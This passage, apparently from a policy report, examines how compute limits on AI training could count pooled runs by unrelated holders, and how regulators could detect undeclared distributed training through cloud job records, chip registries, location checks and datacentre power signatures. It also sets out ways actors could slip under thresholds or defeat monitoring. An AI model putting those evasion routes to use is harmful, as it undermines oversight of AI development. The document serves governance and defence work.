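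Taken literally, this would also cover any bank that accepted quota as security for a loan. NMFS, the federal fisheries agency, later clarified an exception for lenders. To qualify, a lender must be mainly or regularly in the business of lending, and must not catch or process fish or be controlled by a company that does. Lenders that aren't chartered banks or similar institutions must apply every year and name everyone who owns 2% or more of them.

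The definition has no similar exception for fishermen who share risks. A boat that catches more of a species than its quota covers has to stop fishing until it gets more quota, so one unlucky haul of a rare fish can end a small owner's season. Some West Coast fishermen have formed *risk pools*, in which members set aside quota for rare species to help any member who runs short. A manager who can decide who uses the pooled quota may count as controlling all of it.

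People who exceed a limit have 90 days to give up the excess. After that, NMFS revokes it without compensation and redistributes it to other owners. The limits apply even when a contract gives someone control that the ownership records don't show, but NMFS has to find out about the contract before it can enforce them.

The programme also has a limit that applies regardless of who owns or controls the quota or the boats. Each year, quota shares yield *quota pounds*, which are rights to catch a certain weight of fish. Owners must transfer these to a particular boat's account before anyone can use them, and each boat has an annual maximum. If a hundred unconnected owners sent all their pounds to one boat, the maximum would still apply, without anyone having to show that the owners had an agreement.

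### Cash reports and the offence of structuring

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, including some smaller transactions that add up to more than that. If a bank knows that several deposits are by or for the same person, it adds up those made at any of its branches on one business day. It does the same for withdrawals. Deposits of $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon must therefore be reported, but $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday need not be. Deposits at different banks aren't combined either. Banks can exempt some customers from these reports, including government agencies, listed companies and established businesses that regularly handle cash.

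Under 31 USC 5324, it is a crime to structure transactions, or help someone else do so, to evade a report. This covers cases that the daily total misses, because the offence can involve any amount of cash and any number of people, banks or days. It is illegal to give ten friends $9,000 each to deposit in order to avoid a report, but ten friends may each deposit $9,000 of their own for ordinary reasons, even if they go to the bank together. Banks must also report transactions they suspect are structured, usually once these total at least $5,000.

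The difficulty is proving why someone split a transaction. Waldemar Ratzlaf brought $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay off a gambling debt. When the casino told him that it would have to report the payment, he went to several banks and bought cheques for less than $10,000 each. He obviously wanted to avoid a report, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that prosecutors also had to prove he knew that structuring (splitting transactions to avoid reports) was illegal. Congress removed this requirement the same year, which made the offence much easier to prove.

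It also made it easier to punish people who weren't hiding serious wrongdoing, since the offence doesn't depend on where the money came from. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of cases in which the tax agency had seized money for suspected structuring. Where the source of the money was known, it was legal in about nine cases out of ten. In 2019 Congress restricted the agency's power to seize legally earned money for structuring alone.

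### Two systems that permit pooling

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, set limits on the emissions of industrialised countries. Under Article 4, a group of these countries could agree to meet their limits jointly. If the group's total emissions stayed within its combined limit, every member complied, even if some had exceeded their original limits. The agreement had to assign each country a share of the total. If the group exceeded its combined limit, each country was responsible for its own share, and if the group was a regional body such as the EU, that body was also responsible.

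The fifteen countries then in the EU used this provision. The treaty required each of them to cut emissions by 8% from the base year, usually 1990, on average from 2008 to 2012. Their agreement required Luxembourg to cut emissions by 28% but allowed Portugal to increase them by 27%. Together they cut emissions by about 12%, so the group complied.

EU law gives carmakers a similar option. Under Regulation 2019/631, each manufacturer has a target for the average carbon dioxide emissions of its new cars and pays €95 per car for every gram per kilometre above it. Manufacturers can form a pool, which the regulation then treats as one manufacturer. Suppose one company sells 900,000 cars that average 105 grams and another sells 100,000 electric cars that count as zero, and both have a target of 95. The pool's average is

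(900,000 × 105 + 100,000 × 0) ÷ 1,000,000 = 94.5 grams per kilometre

so the pool pays nothing. Alone, the first company would have paid 10 × €95 × 900,000, or €855 million. It can afford to pay the electric carmaker a lot of money to join. Fiat Chrysler made such an arrangement with Tesla in 2019, reportedly worth hundreds of millions of euros.

Both systems can permit pooling because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. California's limit on holding carbon allowances, however, protects the market from manipulation, so who holds them matters. The state can therefore let companies trade freely under its emissions cap while restricting how many allowances any group of them holds.

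Pooling can still raise the total in practice. If the first carmaker had to meet its target alone, the two carmakers' combined average would be 85.5 grams instead of 94.5. The pool lets the first use the room the second leaves under its target. The EU accepts this because the pool still meets the standard for the whole fleet.

The car rules also limit coordination between pool members. Unless all members belong to one corporate group, they may share only their average emissions, their targets and the number of cars registered. They must admit any manufacturer that wants to join on commercially reasonable terms. They must also notify the European Commission and appoint a manager responsible for paying any penalty. Carmakers have a reason to declare a pool, since an undeclared one wouldn't reduce their penalties. Futures traders who coordinate have the opposite incentive, because declaring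 their agreement would mean sharing one limit.

### Five kinds of test

The rules use five kinds of test to decide what to add together. Most systems use more than one.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs honest parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Subsidiaries and shell companies | Unrelated parties who cooperate, and stakes just below the threshold | Investors may have to count holdings they don't manage |
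| Control | Power exercised through loans, supply contracts or shared managers | Equal partners who coordinate with nobody in charge | Lenders and advisers have to show that they don't make the decisions |
| Agreement | Independent parties who act together | Similar behaviour without an agreement, and agreements nobody can prove | Ordinary cooperation can look like a forbidden agreement |
| Common purpose | Splitting by any method and any number of people, if the aim is evasion | People who combine for a legitimate reason, and those whose aim nobody can prove | People with innocent reasons may have to explain themselves to investigators |
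| Timing | Small transactions close together | Transactions spread over a longer period | Unrelated transactions may count together by coincidence |

Ownership is the easiest to check because companies already keep records of it, but the systems count it differently. If one company owns 30% of another that has reached its own limit, California would count none of the second company's holdings towards the first company's limit. The groundfish programme would count 30% of them, and the futures rules would count all of them unless an exemption applied. The rules for Alaska's crab fishery, reproduced by CustomsMobile, treat two businesses as affiliated if one owns at least 10% of the other, or if someone else owns at least 10% of both. Lowering the threshold covers more corporate groups and passive investors, but it does not cover companies with no owners in common.

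Control tests cover some of those companies, but only if somebody controls them. These tests tend to need long lists of exceptions, because a bank protecting its loan and a competitor taking over a business may have similar contractual rights. Proportional counting doesn't work well for control either, because someone who owns half of a company may be able to decide what happens to everything it holds.

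Only an agreement test directly covers parties of equal standing that remain independent, like carmakers in a pool. The test is easy to enforce when the parties want recognition and publish their agreement. Otherwise the regulator has to infer an agreement from their behaviour, as in the Hunt case. The weaker the evidence it accepts, the more often businesses will avoid harmless cooperation.

A test of common purpose doesn't require a formal agreement, and it can apply to one person acting alone. But the structuring law applies only when the purpose is evasion, so it doesn't cover people who openly combine their money for another reason. A rule meant to limit what people can do together would have to name the joint activity as the purpose, whether or not they intended to avoid the rule.

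Timing tests are easy to automate, but people can get around a fixed period by waiting until it ends. The structuring offence avoids this problem by applying over any number of days. The groundfish programme instead limits the quota pounds in a boat's account. Its annual limit counts both used and unused pounds, so a boat can't keep fishing and refilling its account. For some species, a second limit caps the unused pounds in the account at any one time, which prevents hoarding.

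## Rules on pooling compute by contract, affiliate or joint venture

No government appears to limit how much compute separate holders may combine. The closest precedent is a US export rule of January 2025, which allotted countries and companies fixed quantities of AI chips. It counted the chips of a company's subsidiaries together but did not stop unrelated small buyers from pooling theirs. US state AI laws add up affiliates' revenue but not their compute.

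### The AI Diffusion Rule

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the rule. Buyers in eighteen allied countries could still get chips fairly easily, most other countries got a quota, and the existing near-ban on sales to China and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed in place.

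BIS measured chips in Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100 this is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

A country could receive 790 million TPP under licence from 2025 to 2027, or up to twice that if its government gave the US security assurances. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) puts the basic quota at roughly 50,000 high-end chips.

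The exemption behind the thirty holders' 1,700 H100s, 26.9 million TPP per recipient per calendar year, was separate from this quota. A White House fact sheet, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes* (2025), said that it covered the "overwhelming majority" of orders. But small orders add up:

30 × 26.9 million = 807 million TPP

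In one year, thirty exempt recipients in a country would together have had slightly more computing power than the country's licensed quota, and twenty-nine slightly less. The exemption renewed every January, while the quota had to last three years. Ten recipients that used the exemption fully in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would have reached 807 million, the same total as thirty in one year. Thirty that did so for all three years would have had about 153,000 H100s, three times the quota.

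BIS closed the more obvious ways of multiplying the exemption. The limit applied to the total a recipient got from all exporters, so ordering from ten sellers didn't raise it. Recipients had to certify to each seller that they were within the limit and tell BIS when they reached it. The recipient was defined as the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so thirty subsidiaries of one company shared a single exemption. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country couldn't use the exemption anywhere.

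The exemption's conditions don't mention joint use by unrelated recipients. A recipient promised not to pass the chips to prohibited users and not to exceed its own limit, but it didn't have to disclose what it would train, or with whom. BIS did ask similar questions of exporters using a different exception, for some chips going to China. They had to state whether the chips would go into a cluster, how powerful the finished cluster would be and whether outsiders would use it. The drafters also had wording for loose cooperation, but they applied it to shareholders and not to chips. Where large data centres had to report investments from embargoed countries, the rule added up the stakes of investors with "formal or informal arrangements to act in concert".

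A separate control on model weights (a model's trained parameters) could still have applied to a pool. It required a licence to send the unpublished weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations or more to another country, or to a new user in the same country. BIS would normally have refused a licence for recipients based outside the allied countries. The operation count included all of a model's training, whoever did it. The thirty holders' model would pass 10^26 on about day 57, and every exchange of the shared parameters after that would arguably have needed a licence. But the control didn't apply to published models, so a pool could have avoided it by publishing its model throughout training.

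Larger companies could apply to become *validated end users*, which accepted strict security conditions in return for much bigger allowances. Outside the allied countries, such a company could have the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027, in each country where BIS had approved it. BIS set these figures to keep one company's cluster about a year behind the size needed for the most advanced models. Under the rule's schedule, three companies could have closed that gap by pooling. Each could have 1.9 billion TPP in early 2026, when the frontier was 5.1 billion TPP by BIS's implied estimate, which is the allowance it set for a year later. One company with approvals in three countries could also have closed the gap by combining its own allowances.

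The rule forbade validated companies from training a model above the 10^26 threshold "in whole or in part" outside the allied countries without permission. Even a company that supplied only a thirtieth of the compute would have broken that condition. BIS attached no similar condition to the small exemption, presumably because it didn't expect 1,700 chips to matter.

None of this has been tested in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month BIS said it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Kharon, a company that tracks trade restrictions. The rule was still in the regulations in January 2026, when BIS issued a new rule on chips for China, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

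### Chip-export rules in 2026

The rules BIS now enforces depend mainly on where a company has its headquarters, not on how many chips it already has. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance under which subsidiaries of companies based in Macau or an embargoed country such as China need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate.

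In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased its policy on sales to China itself and now considers applications for certain chips case by case. The law firm Finnegan lists the conditions, which include a 50% cap on shipments to China and Macau. That cap restricts sellers, so it gives buyers no individual allowances to pool.

An interim rule in force since 19 November 2026 extends the controls to remote access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), chips need a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" compute to or for companies with a parent in an embargoed country or Macau. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for US-based companies. It is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries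 to get round existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The rule could affect a pool even though it isn't about pooling. Suppose one of the thirty holders is the foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company, and every holder receives the finished model. The other twenty-nine have arguably provided compute for a Chinese company. Whether they need a licence depends on what counts as "significant", and on whether a holder that runs its own share of a joint project is providing compute "for" its partners. A pool faces much less risk if it has no such member and its holders already have their chips.

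### Affiliates in state AI laws

California's SB 53 adds together the revenue of companies under common control. The same approach would suit a rule on combined compute, but the law's compute test applies to one "person" at a time.

That leaves a gap if one company spreads the run over thirty subsidiaries. Their revenue would count together, but on a strict reading no subsidiary would have used 10^26 operations, so none would be a frontier developer and the revenue test would never apply. A court would probably not let the company avoid the rules this way, and might find, for instance, that the parent had used all its subsidiaries' compute. Legislators could close the gap by adding "together with its affiliates" to the compute test.

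Even if California, New York and Illinois all counted affiliates' compute together, that would not affect the thirty unrelated holders, because none of them controls another.

### What an aggregation rule would need

MIRI's draft treaty bans combining unregistered chips into a large cluster, but it has no tradable or individual allowances for a pool to draw on. No published proposal seems to explain how to count a pool's compute against its members' allowances. One could build such a rule from the Diffusion Rule and the older quota systems, though nobody has proposed this combination.

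The most important choice is which link between holders causes their compute to be counted together. Ownership and control tests would miss the thirty holders. An agreement test would cover them if they sign a contract, but perhaps not if each takes the latest version of a model, trains it further and passes it on. The most direct link is the model itself. Under a *shared-weights* test, two holders would belong to the same pool if compute from both went into the same trained parameters, whatever their contract called the arrangement.

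Compute should count towards a model if it updated the model's parameters, trained an earlier version or a part later merged into it, or generated unpublished training data for it. The Diffusion Rule already counted the operations that generated training data if more than 10% of a model's training used unpublished data from a single generating model. In that case, it also counted the operations that trained the generating model if that model was unpublished. BIS specified that no operation should count twice.

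Without an exception, this test would cover far too much. Anyone who fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B would be in a pool with Meta and would start with 3.8×10^25 operations already counted toward their total. The rule could ignore the compute used to train a published model unless the holder, an affiliate or a partner had supplied some of it. Strangers could then take turns training a model by publishing every version, but stopping them would mean restricting what everyone else may do with published models.

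The rule must also specify whose allowance the regulator charges. Suppose the thirty holders contribute 5.8×10^24 operations each. If the regulator charges each holder only for its own contribution, the charges add up to the compute actually used, but nothing limits the size of the pool. If it charges every holder for the full 1.7×10^26, the charges add up to 5.2×10^27, thirty times the operations actually performed, and can't be used to enforce an aggregate cap.

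It would be better to keep two records. Write cᵢ for the operations that holder i contributes:

charge to holder i = cᵢ

model total = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ + compute inherited from earlier versions

The regulator would use the charges to enforce allowances and any aggregate cap. It would compare each model's total with a separate limit for unlicensed models. That limit could equal one holder's allowance. In effect, this adds a threshold for each training run to the system of allowances.

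Both records should be in operations, even if the allowances are in chips. Counting only the chips running at the same time would miss a relay, while counting all 51,000 would penalise thirty holders for a run that one holder could lawfully complete in eight years. The regulator would have to choose a period for converting chips into operations, because the same chips perform several times as many operations in a year as in 100 days. It should count operations performed rather than effective compute, since estimates of how much compute pooling wastes are far too rough for a legal limit.

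The pool's operator is the obvious choice to be responsible for the model total. Each member could be responsible for its own figures and for checking that the operator had declared the pool before work began. Few universities would join a pool of thirty if each were liable for all the others' mistakes, but making only the operator liable would let the members appoint a company with no assets as operator. In a pool without an operator, each member above a certain size would have to file the declaration unless another member already had.

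The declaration needs to come before training. The Diffusion Rule required validated companies to report their chips twice a year, which is reasonable for hardware that stays in one place. But the thirty holders would pass 10^25 operations on the sixth day and finish training in 100 days, so a half-yearly report might arrive after every member had a copy of the model. The declaration should name the members and their ultimate parents, the operator, the starting model, the planned total of operations and everyone who will receive the weights. The operator would update it if the planned total rose substantially.

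Most cooperation shouldn't require a declaration. The rule could exempt any joint model whose total compute stays within one allowance, because a single member could have trained it alone. It could also exempt cloud companies that rent out chips and get no rights in the model, much as the fishing rules exempt banks. These companies would report how much compute their customers used but wouldn't become members of the pool. Sharing code, test results or text written by people wouldn't count as pooling, since none of it puts another holder's compute into the model.

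### Five test cases

The table shows which links would connect the holders in five situations.

| Situation | Ownership | Control | Agreement | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | Usually | Only if they train one model |
| Equal joint venture | Depends on the percentage | Often not | Yes | Yes |
| Service contract that returns the weights | No | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
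| Sale of a partly trained model | No | No | Only to the sale | Yes |
| Volunteer network with no owner | No | No | Doubtful | Yes |

Subsidiaries are the easiest case. As under the Diffusion Rule, a company's thirty subsidiaries would share one allowance of 1,700 H100s, even if they never trained anything together. The rule therefore needs an ownership test as well as the shared-weights test, which alone would let a company collect thirty allowances and use them for thirty separate models. Part-owned companies are harder. The Diffusion Rule's exemption referred to the parent with "ultimate ownership" of the chips but gave no percentage.

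An equal joint venture has no single parent, so a rule based on ultimate parents might give it an allowance of its own. Two companies would then have three allowances. Thirty companies could set up a venture for every possible pair:

30 × 29 ÷ 2 = 435

That would bring 435 extra allowances, or about 740,000 H100s. The simplest solution is to give joint ventures no allowance and make the owners contribute from theirs. Dividing a venture's compute use between its owners isn't enough by itself, because the venture could put two full allowances into one model while each owner stayed within its own limit. Counting the total compute used for each model would reveal the combined amount. BIS required companies that jointly owned and operated a validated data centre to apply together, but the rule didn't reduce the allowances they held separately.

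The service contract is the easiest arrangement to confuse with ordinary business. Suppose one university pays the other twenty-nine holders to train copies of its model on their own chips, return the updated parameters and keep nothing. The Diffusion Rule's exemption generally counted chips against their owner, so the university could have used any number of other people's chips. An owner based in an allied country could instead count its chips against the limit of whoever operated them. If the allowance limited compute use instead, the regulator could count the compute against the customer, as it would for cloud rental, and the university would have used thirty times its allowance. If the contractors kept copies of the model, they would be members of the pool and the compute would count against their own allowances. Either way, each operation counts against only one holder's allowance,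 and the total for the model is 1.7×10^26 operations.

A company might have a good reason to sell a partly trained model, such as running out of money, but the compute already used should still count toward the model's limit after the sale. Otherwise, holders could pass a model down a chain of buyers, each of whom would seem to have used only 5.8×10^24 operations. If the model had already used one full allowance, the buyer could run it but would need a licence to train it further. The seller would have to supply a signed history of the compute, and a buyer without one should have to assume that the model is at the limit. New York's legislature treated legal duties similarly in its June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which made a buyer who took over all the rights in a frontier model its developer.

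The rule works worst for a volunteer network. The shared-weights test gives the right total, but there may be nobody to hold responsible for it. So far, the large networks have had organisers. Covenant AI, for example, ran the Covenant-72B project and checked the contributions, so it could have filed a declaration. In a network with no organiser, only the duty on larger members would remain. If that duty applied above 16 H100-equivalents, the size at which MIRI's draft requires registration, about 180 contributors at that size could reach 10^25 operations in 100 days without anyone having to file, and about 1,800 could reach 10^26. A lower cut-off would impose duties on people with one or two graphics cards, who may not know how many others have joined.

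### The case for permitting declared pools

Some holders can train a large model only by pooling their compute. In 2025 two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open model some way behind the frontier, with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training it took about 6.3×10^24 operations, slightly more than one of the thirty holders can perform in 100 days.

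Public supercomputers have this problem even when all the chips are in one building. The Swiss centre's Alps machine has over 10,000 chips of the H100's generation, about six allowances' worth, and researchers from many institutions use it. The centre is far over the limit if it counts as the holder. If the users count as the holders, each may be within the limit, but several would form a pool as soon as they trained a model together. Small states that bought a machine jointly would be in the same position.

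A ban on pooling would also favour organisations that are already large. Under the Diffusion Rule, a validated company could have had over sixty times as many chips in one country in 2027 as a recipient that had used the full small exemption for three years. To be validated, a company needed yearly outside audits, vetted staff, and either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion-detection system. Thirty universities probably couldn't each afford these measures, but together they could pay for one secure site.

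Security is the strongest reason for caution about pools that stay spread out. In a DiLoCo run across thirty sites, each site has a full copy of the model, so a thief needs to break into only one. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered even one diversion of the most advanced models' weights an extreme risk, because weights are so easy to copy. It required tight controls on any connection fast enough to extract the weights within six months. In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model, the holders send updates covering the whole model every 33 minutes. A regulator could permit these exchanges only with other safeguards, such as encryption and approved equipment at every site.

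Permitting pools also makes them easier to supervise. The regulator knows who the members are and when training starts, and if the operator understates the total compute, inspectors know whose records to compare. If every pool is illegal, a group of universities has the same reason to conceal its pool as a developer with something to hide.

### Banning, counting or licensing pools

| Policy | What the thirty holders could train | What the regulator has to do | Main drawback |
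|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all pools | No joint model | Look for any joint training | Stops small collaborations as well |
| Count the pool as one holder | A model of up to 5.8×10^24 operations | Add up the contributions | Rules out large public models |
| License pools above one allowance | Up to the licensed total, at most 1.7×10^26 | Judge applications and monitor runs | Slow, and open to lobbying |

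Banning pooling completely would achieve little more than counting the pool as one holder. Under that rule, the thirty could each contribute about 1.9×10^23 operations, together no more than one holder has alone. If they worked over slow connections, the result would be worth only about 3×10^24 operations at a single site, so nobody would pool to gain power. A ban is simpler to enforce, because inspectors who find joint training don't have to measure it. But it would also outlaw student projects and shared experiments far too small to matter.

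Counting the pool as one holder seems the better default. Officials wouldn't have to decide who deserves more compute, and members could still share the cost of a model that any of them could have trained alone. This wouldn't help universities that need several allowances, so the regulator would have to offer them licences.

A licence could cap the total compute, require security measures and tests before release, and require the operator to report progress. But a large company might recruit twenty-nine small partners and call the result a research consortium. The regulator could discourage this by limiting the share of the compute that any member and its affiliates may supply, and by requiring equal access to the finished model.

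Whether licences make sense depends on what the allowances are for. Scher and colleagues wrote MIRI's draft treaty to prevent anyone from training more capable general AI. In their view, a university consortium's model would be as dangerous as a company's, so licences would serve no purpose. BIS instead wanted to keep the most advanced models away from particular countries while letting others benefit, and it was prepared to approve very large clusters for companies that met its conditions. A regulator with that aim has no good reason to refuse a well-secured consortium what it would allow a single company. It could count every pool as one holder by default and raise the limit for pools that qualify for a licence.

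## Detecting pooled runs that are not declared

To detect an undeclared pool, a regulator has to recognise that training jobs at different sites belong to a single run. Cloud companies are best placed to help, because they already record much of the information that a regulator would want to compare. Their records don't cover chips that owners run themselves, so for those a regulator has to rely more on chip registries, inspections and people who report what they know.

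### Adding up cloud jobs

Seferis and Fist propose a procedure for finding runs that a customer has split into several jobs. It uses four figures that cloud companies can record for each job without reading the customer's code or data: the total number of operations, the operations per second, the bandwidth between machines, and the amount of data the job exchanges with other jobs.

The company first screens each job. If the customer declares that the job is training, the company labels it as training. Otherwise, the company compares the job's operations, speed and bandwidth with a threshold for each. It labels a job that exceeds all three thresholds as training and a job that exceeds one or two as potentially training. It can ignore the rest.

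For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest screening at 10^24, because many smaller jobs may add up to one large run. They would rather inspect some harmless jobs than miss a dangerous one, and they consider this acceptable because only a few companies can afford frontier training. The same hundredfold margin would be more of a nuisance for the EU's threshold of 10^25, because cloud companies would have to flag every job above 10^23 operations. A single one of the thirty holders performs that many operations in less than two days.

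Next, the company takes all of one customer's jobs that might be training and adds together the operations of:

- jobs that follow one another
- jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data
- combinations of the two

An inspector investigates further if the jobs' total compute exceeds the legal threshold, or if the jobs together are fast enough to train a frontier model within three or four years. Reaching 10^26 operations in three years takes about 10^18 operations per second. The speed test can therefore catch a fast run near its start, before its total compute passes the threshold.

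The limit on exchanged data is harder to set. Seferis and Fist would multiply the size of a frontier model by the number of updates in its training, then lower the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe. For the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model, with 16-bit parameters and 432,000 steps in 100 days, the starting figure is

200 gigabytes × 432,000 = 86,400 terabytes

Whether the procedure can detect a DiLoCo run depends on the safety margin. If the thirty holders exchanged 4-bit updates every hundred steps, each would send and receive about 430 terabytes over the whole run. They would never reach the limit of 864 terabytes that comes from dividing the starting figure by 100, but on about day 20 they would pass the limit of 86 terabytes that comes from dividing it by 1,000.

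Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. They also assume that these companies know who their customers are, can record the necessary figures without invading their privacy, and report large jobs to one another or to a regulator. Finally, they assume that developers want to finish a model within about 18 months. It would therefore be enough for the procedure to delay a forbidden run by three years or more, even if it couldn't prevent the run, since the rest of the field would have moved on by then.

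So far, companies share reports only to a limited extent. Seferis and Fist see politics as the main obstacle, because several countries would have to agree on a common system. A pool also weakens the assumption about the number of cloud companies, because probably far more than ten can host a job on 1,700 chips.

The procedure fails if the parts of a run exchange hardly any data, as when holders train separate experts and someone joins them later. Seferis and Fist think DiLoCo would still be detectable, because even after a thousandfold reduction in traffic, a frontier run would exchange a lot of data at regular intervals, and an ordinary training job has no reason to exchange data with outside sites. They also doubted that such methods would scale, because the experiments they cite used only four sites with eight chips each. Covenant-72B has since gone well beyond that scale, so their case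 now depends mostly on the traffic being detectable.

### Pools of separate customers

The procedure examines one customer at a time, so it would miss a pool of separate organisations. If the thirty holders rented their chips from cloud companies and didn't declare their joint run, screening would mark all their jobs as potentially training. But each customer's total would be only 5.8×10^24 operations, about 6% of the legal threshold, and each would run at 6.7×10^17 operations per second, also too slow to attract attention. The procedure would clear all thirty customers, although their joint run would exceed the threshold.

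Identity checks would connect subsidiaries of one company but not unrelated allowance holders, so the cloud companies have to look for links between the jobs. Data exchange is a good link to look for in a parallel run, because the companies could add up the compute used by any jobs that exchange enough data, regardless of who ordered them.

A relay is harder to detect. Cloud companies can reasonably add up one customer's successive jobs, but adding up jobs across customers would combine unrelated work. Eighteen unrelated businesses that each rented 1,700 chips for 100 days, one after another, would together appear to have passed 10^26 operations. The cloud companies would need evidence that one job had continued training another job's model. An aggregation rule based on shared weights would require customers to disclose this, but a customer who ignores the rule may also give a false answer.

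Links between customers of different cloud companies are even harder to find. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. Cloud billing records are usable now, and identity checks for buyers of large amounts of compute need only ordinary engineering work. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and no billing records cover chips that a holder keeps in its own building. Ansari also notes that software for recognising AI training from such records has reached 95% accuracy with cooperative users, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to evade detection.

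### Runs outside the cloud

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, is much less optimistic, partly because the paper considers a harder case, in which a well-funded developer owns its chips, so no cloud company sees the jobs. The developer spreads the chips over sites too small for registration under MIRI's draft treaty. Rahman estimates that 34 such sites, with about $31 million of hardware, could exceed the EU's threshold. Exceeding California's would take about 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion.

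These estimates account for the compute that splitting a run wastes. However, small sites can hold only small models, and training a small model for very long is inefficient. The run that reaches 10^26 operations would produce a model only about as good as one from a well-proportioned single-site run of 2.1×10^25. Rahman also allows up to two years for training, assumes that the developer has enough fresh data, and extrapolates to far more copies of the model than anyone has tried. The estimate for the EU's threshold is therefore more reliable than the one for California's.

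Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else:

| Countermeasure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of traffic by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
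| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

The ratings, which are one researcher's judgment rather than measurements, suggest that the measures' effectiveness depends heavily on who the holders are. Two of the measures Rahman recommends would be highly effective against thirty private companies, but none would be highly effective against thirty institutes working for a hostile government, where whistleblower programmes would hardly help. The memory limit that MIRI has since added to its draft treaty is equally useful in both cases.

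The very low rating for traffic monitoring is for an internet provider, while Seferis and Fist, who rely on traffic to find parallel runs, have a cloud company in mind. A cloud company can see that a job is probably training and that it regularly exchanges data with another job. An internet provider sees only encrypted data passing between two addresses and has to judge it by volume and destination. Rahman thinks this kind of monitoring is too easy to resist. Traffic may therefore be good evidence only when a cloud company can match it to particular jobs.

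### Registries and location checks

A chip registry records who has each AI chip and when it changes hands or goes out of use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Distributed training lets many sites act as one, and hidden sites may be difficult to detect, whereas the chips all come from a narrow supply chain. Rahman adds that a registry is especially useful against split runs, because they waste compute and so need more chips than a run at a single site.

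Location checks make a registry harder to cheat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how they would work. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most about 1,500 km away. Answers to several servers narrow down the location. A slow answer proves little, but a regulator can treat it as suspicious and investigate.

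This works only if nobody can copy the key out of the chip. Ansari considers a software version feasible in the near term and cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million over several years, with a few dozen servers. A version with strong protection against tampering needs more research. Rahman points out that many chips already in use can't run such checks, a gap that will last as long as those chips are in use.

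Registries and location checks can reveal that chips are missing, but not that lawful holders are training a model together. They do give the regulator a complete list of places to look.

### Checking known sites

At a registered site, a regulator can ask the operator to account for how the chips' time was used. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator logs every job, and inspectors check the log, for example by re-running parts of some jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained time is too short for a forbidden run.

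Pooling complicates that last step. Suppose a regulator lets each of the thirty holders leave 10% of its compute over 100 days unexplained. Each can then leave 5.8×10^23 operations unexplained, far below the EU's threshold, but all thirty together can leave 1.7×10^25, well above it. The regulator would have to set a limit on total unexplained compute across all the sites and divide it among them.

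A power meter can help check an operator's claims. Chips in a training run work in step, which gives the site's power use a recognisable rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations of operators who claimed to be running only finished models, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

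Operators can try to evade this method too, but seven of the eight countermeasures that Kimpson and colleagues tested didn't work. With a full day of measurements, the method still caught at least 87% of runs that used the eighth. In small-scale training, that countermeasure also required about two to four times as much compute to reach the same result.

The method should work at a pool's sites, since the chips within each site still train in step. It would expose a holder that claimed not to be training. But it can't distinguish a holder's own training from its share of a joint run, so it is less useful if holders are legally allowed to train models on their own.

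Records of the data entering and leaving a site could help detect undeclared pools. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes equipment that stores a short, timestamped fingerprint of all this traffic. If the regulator asks, the operator has to show that its declared jobs match the fingerprints. Members of an undeclared pool would then have to explain the updates they had exchanged. The method verifies only clusters that a regulator already knows about, and the paper leaves the problem of undeclared chips to others.

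### Limiting the links between chips

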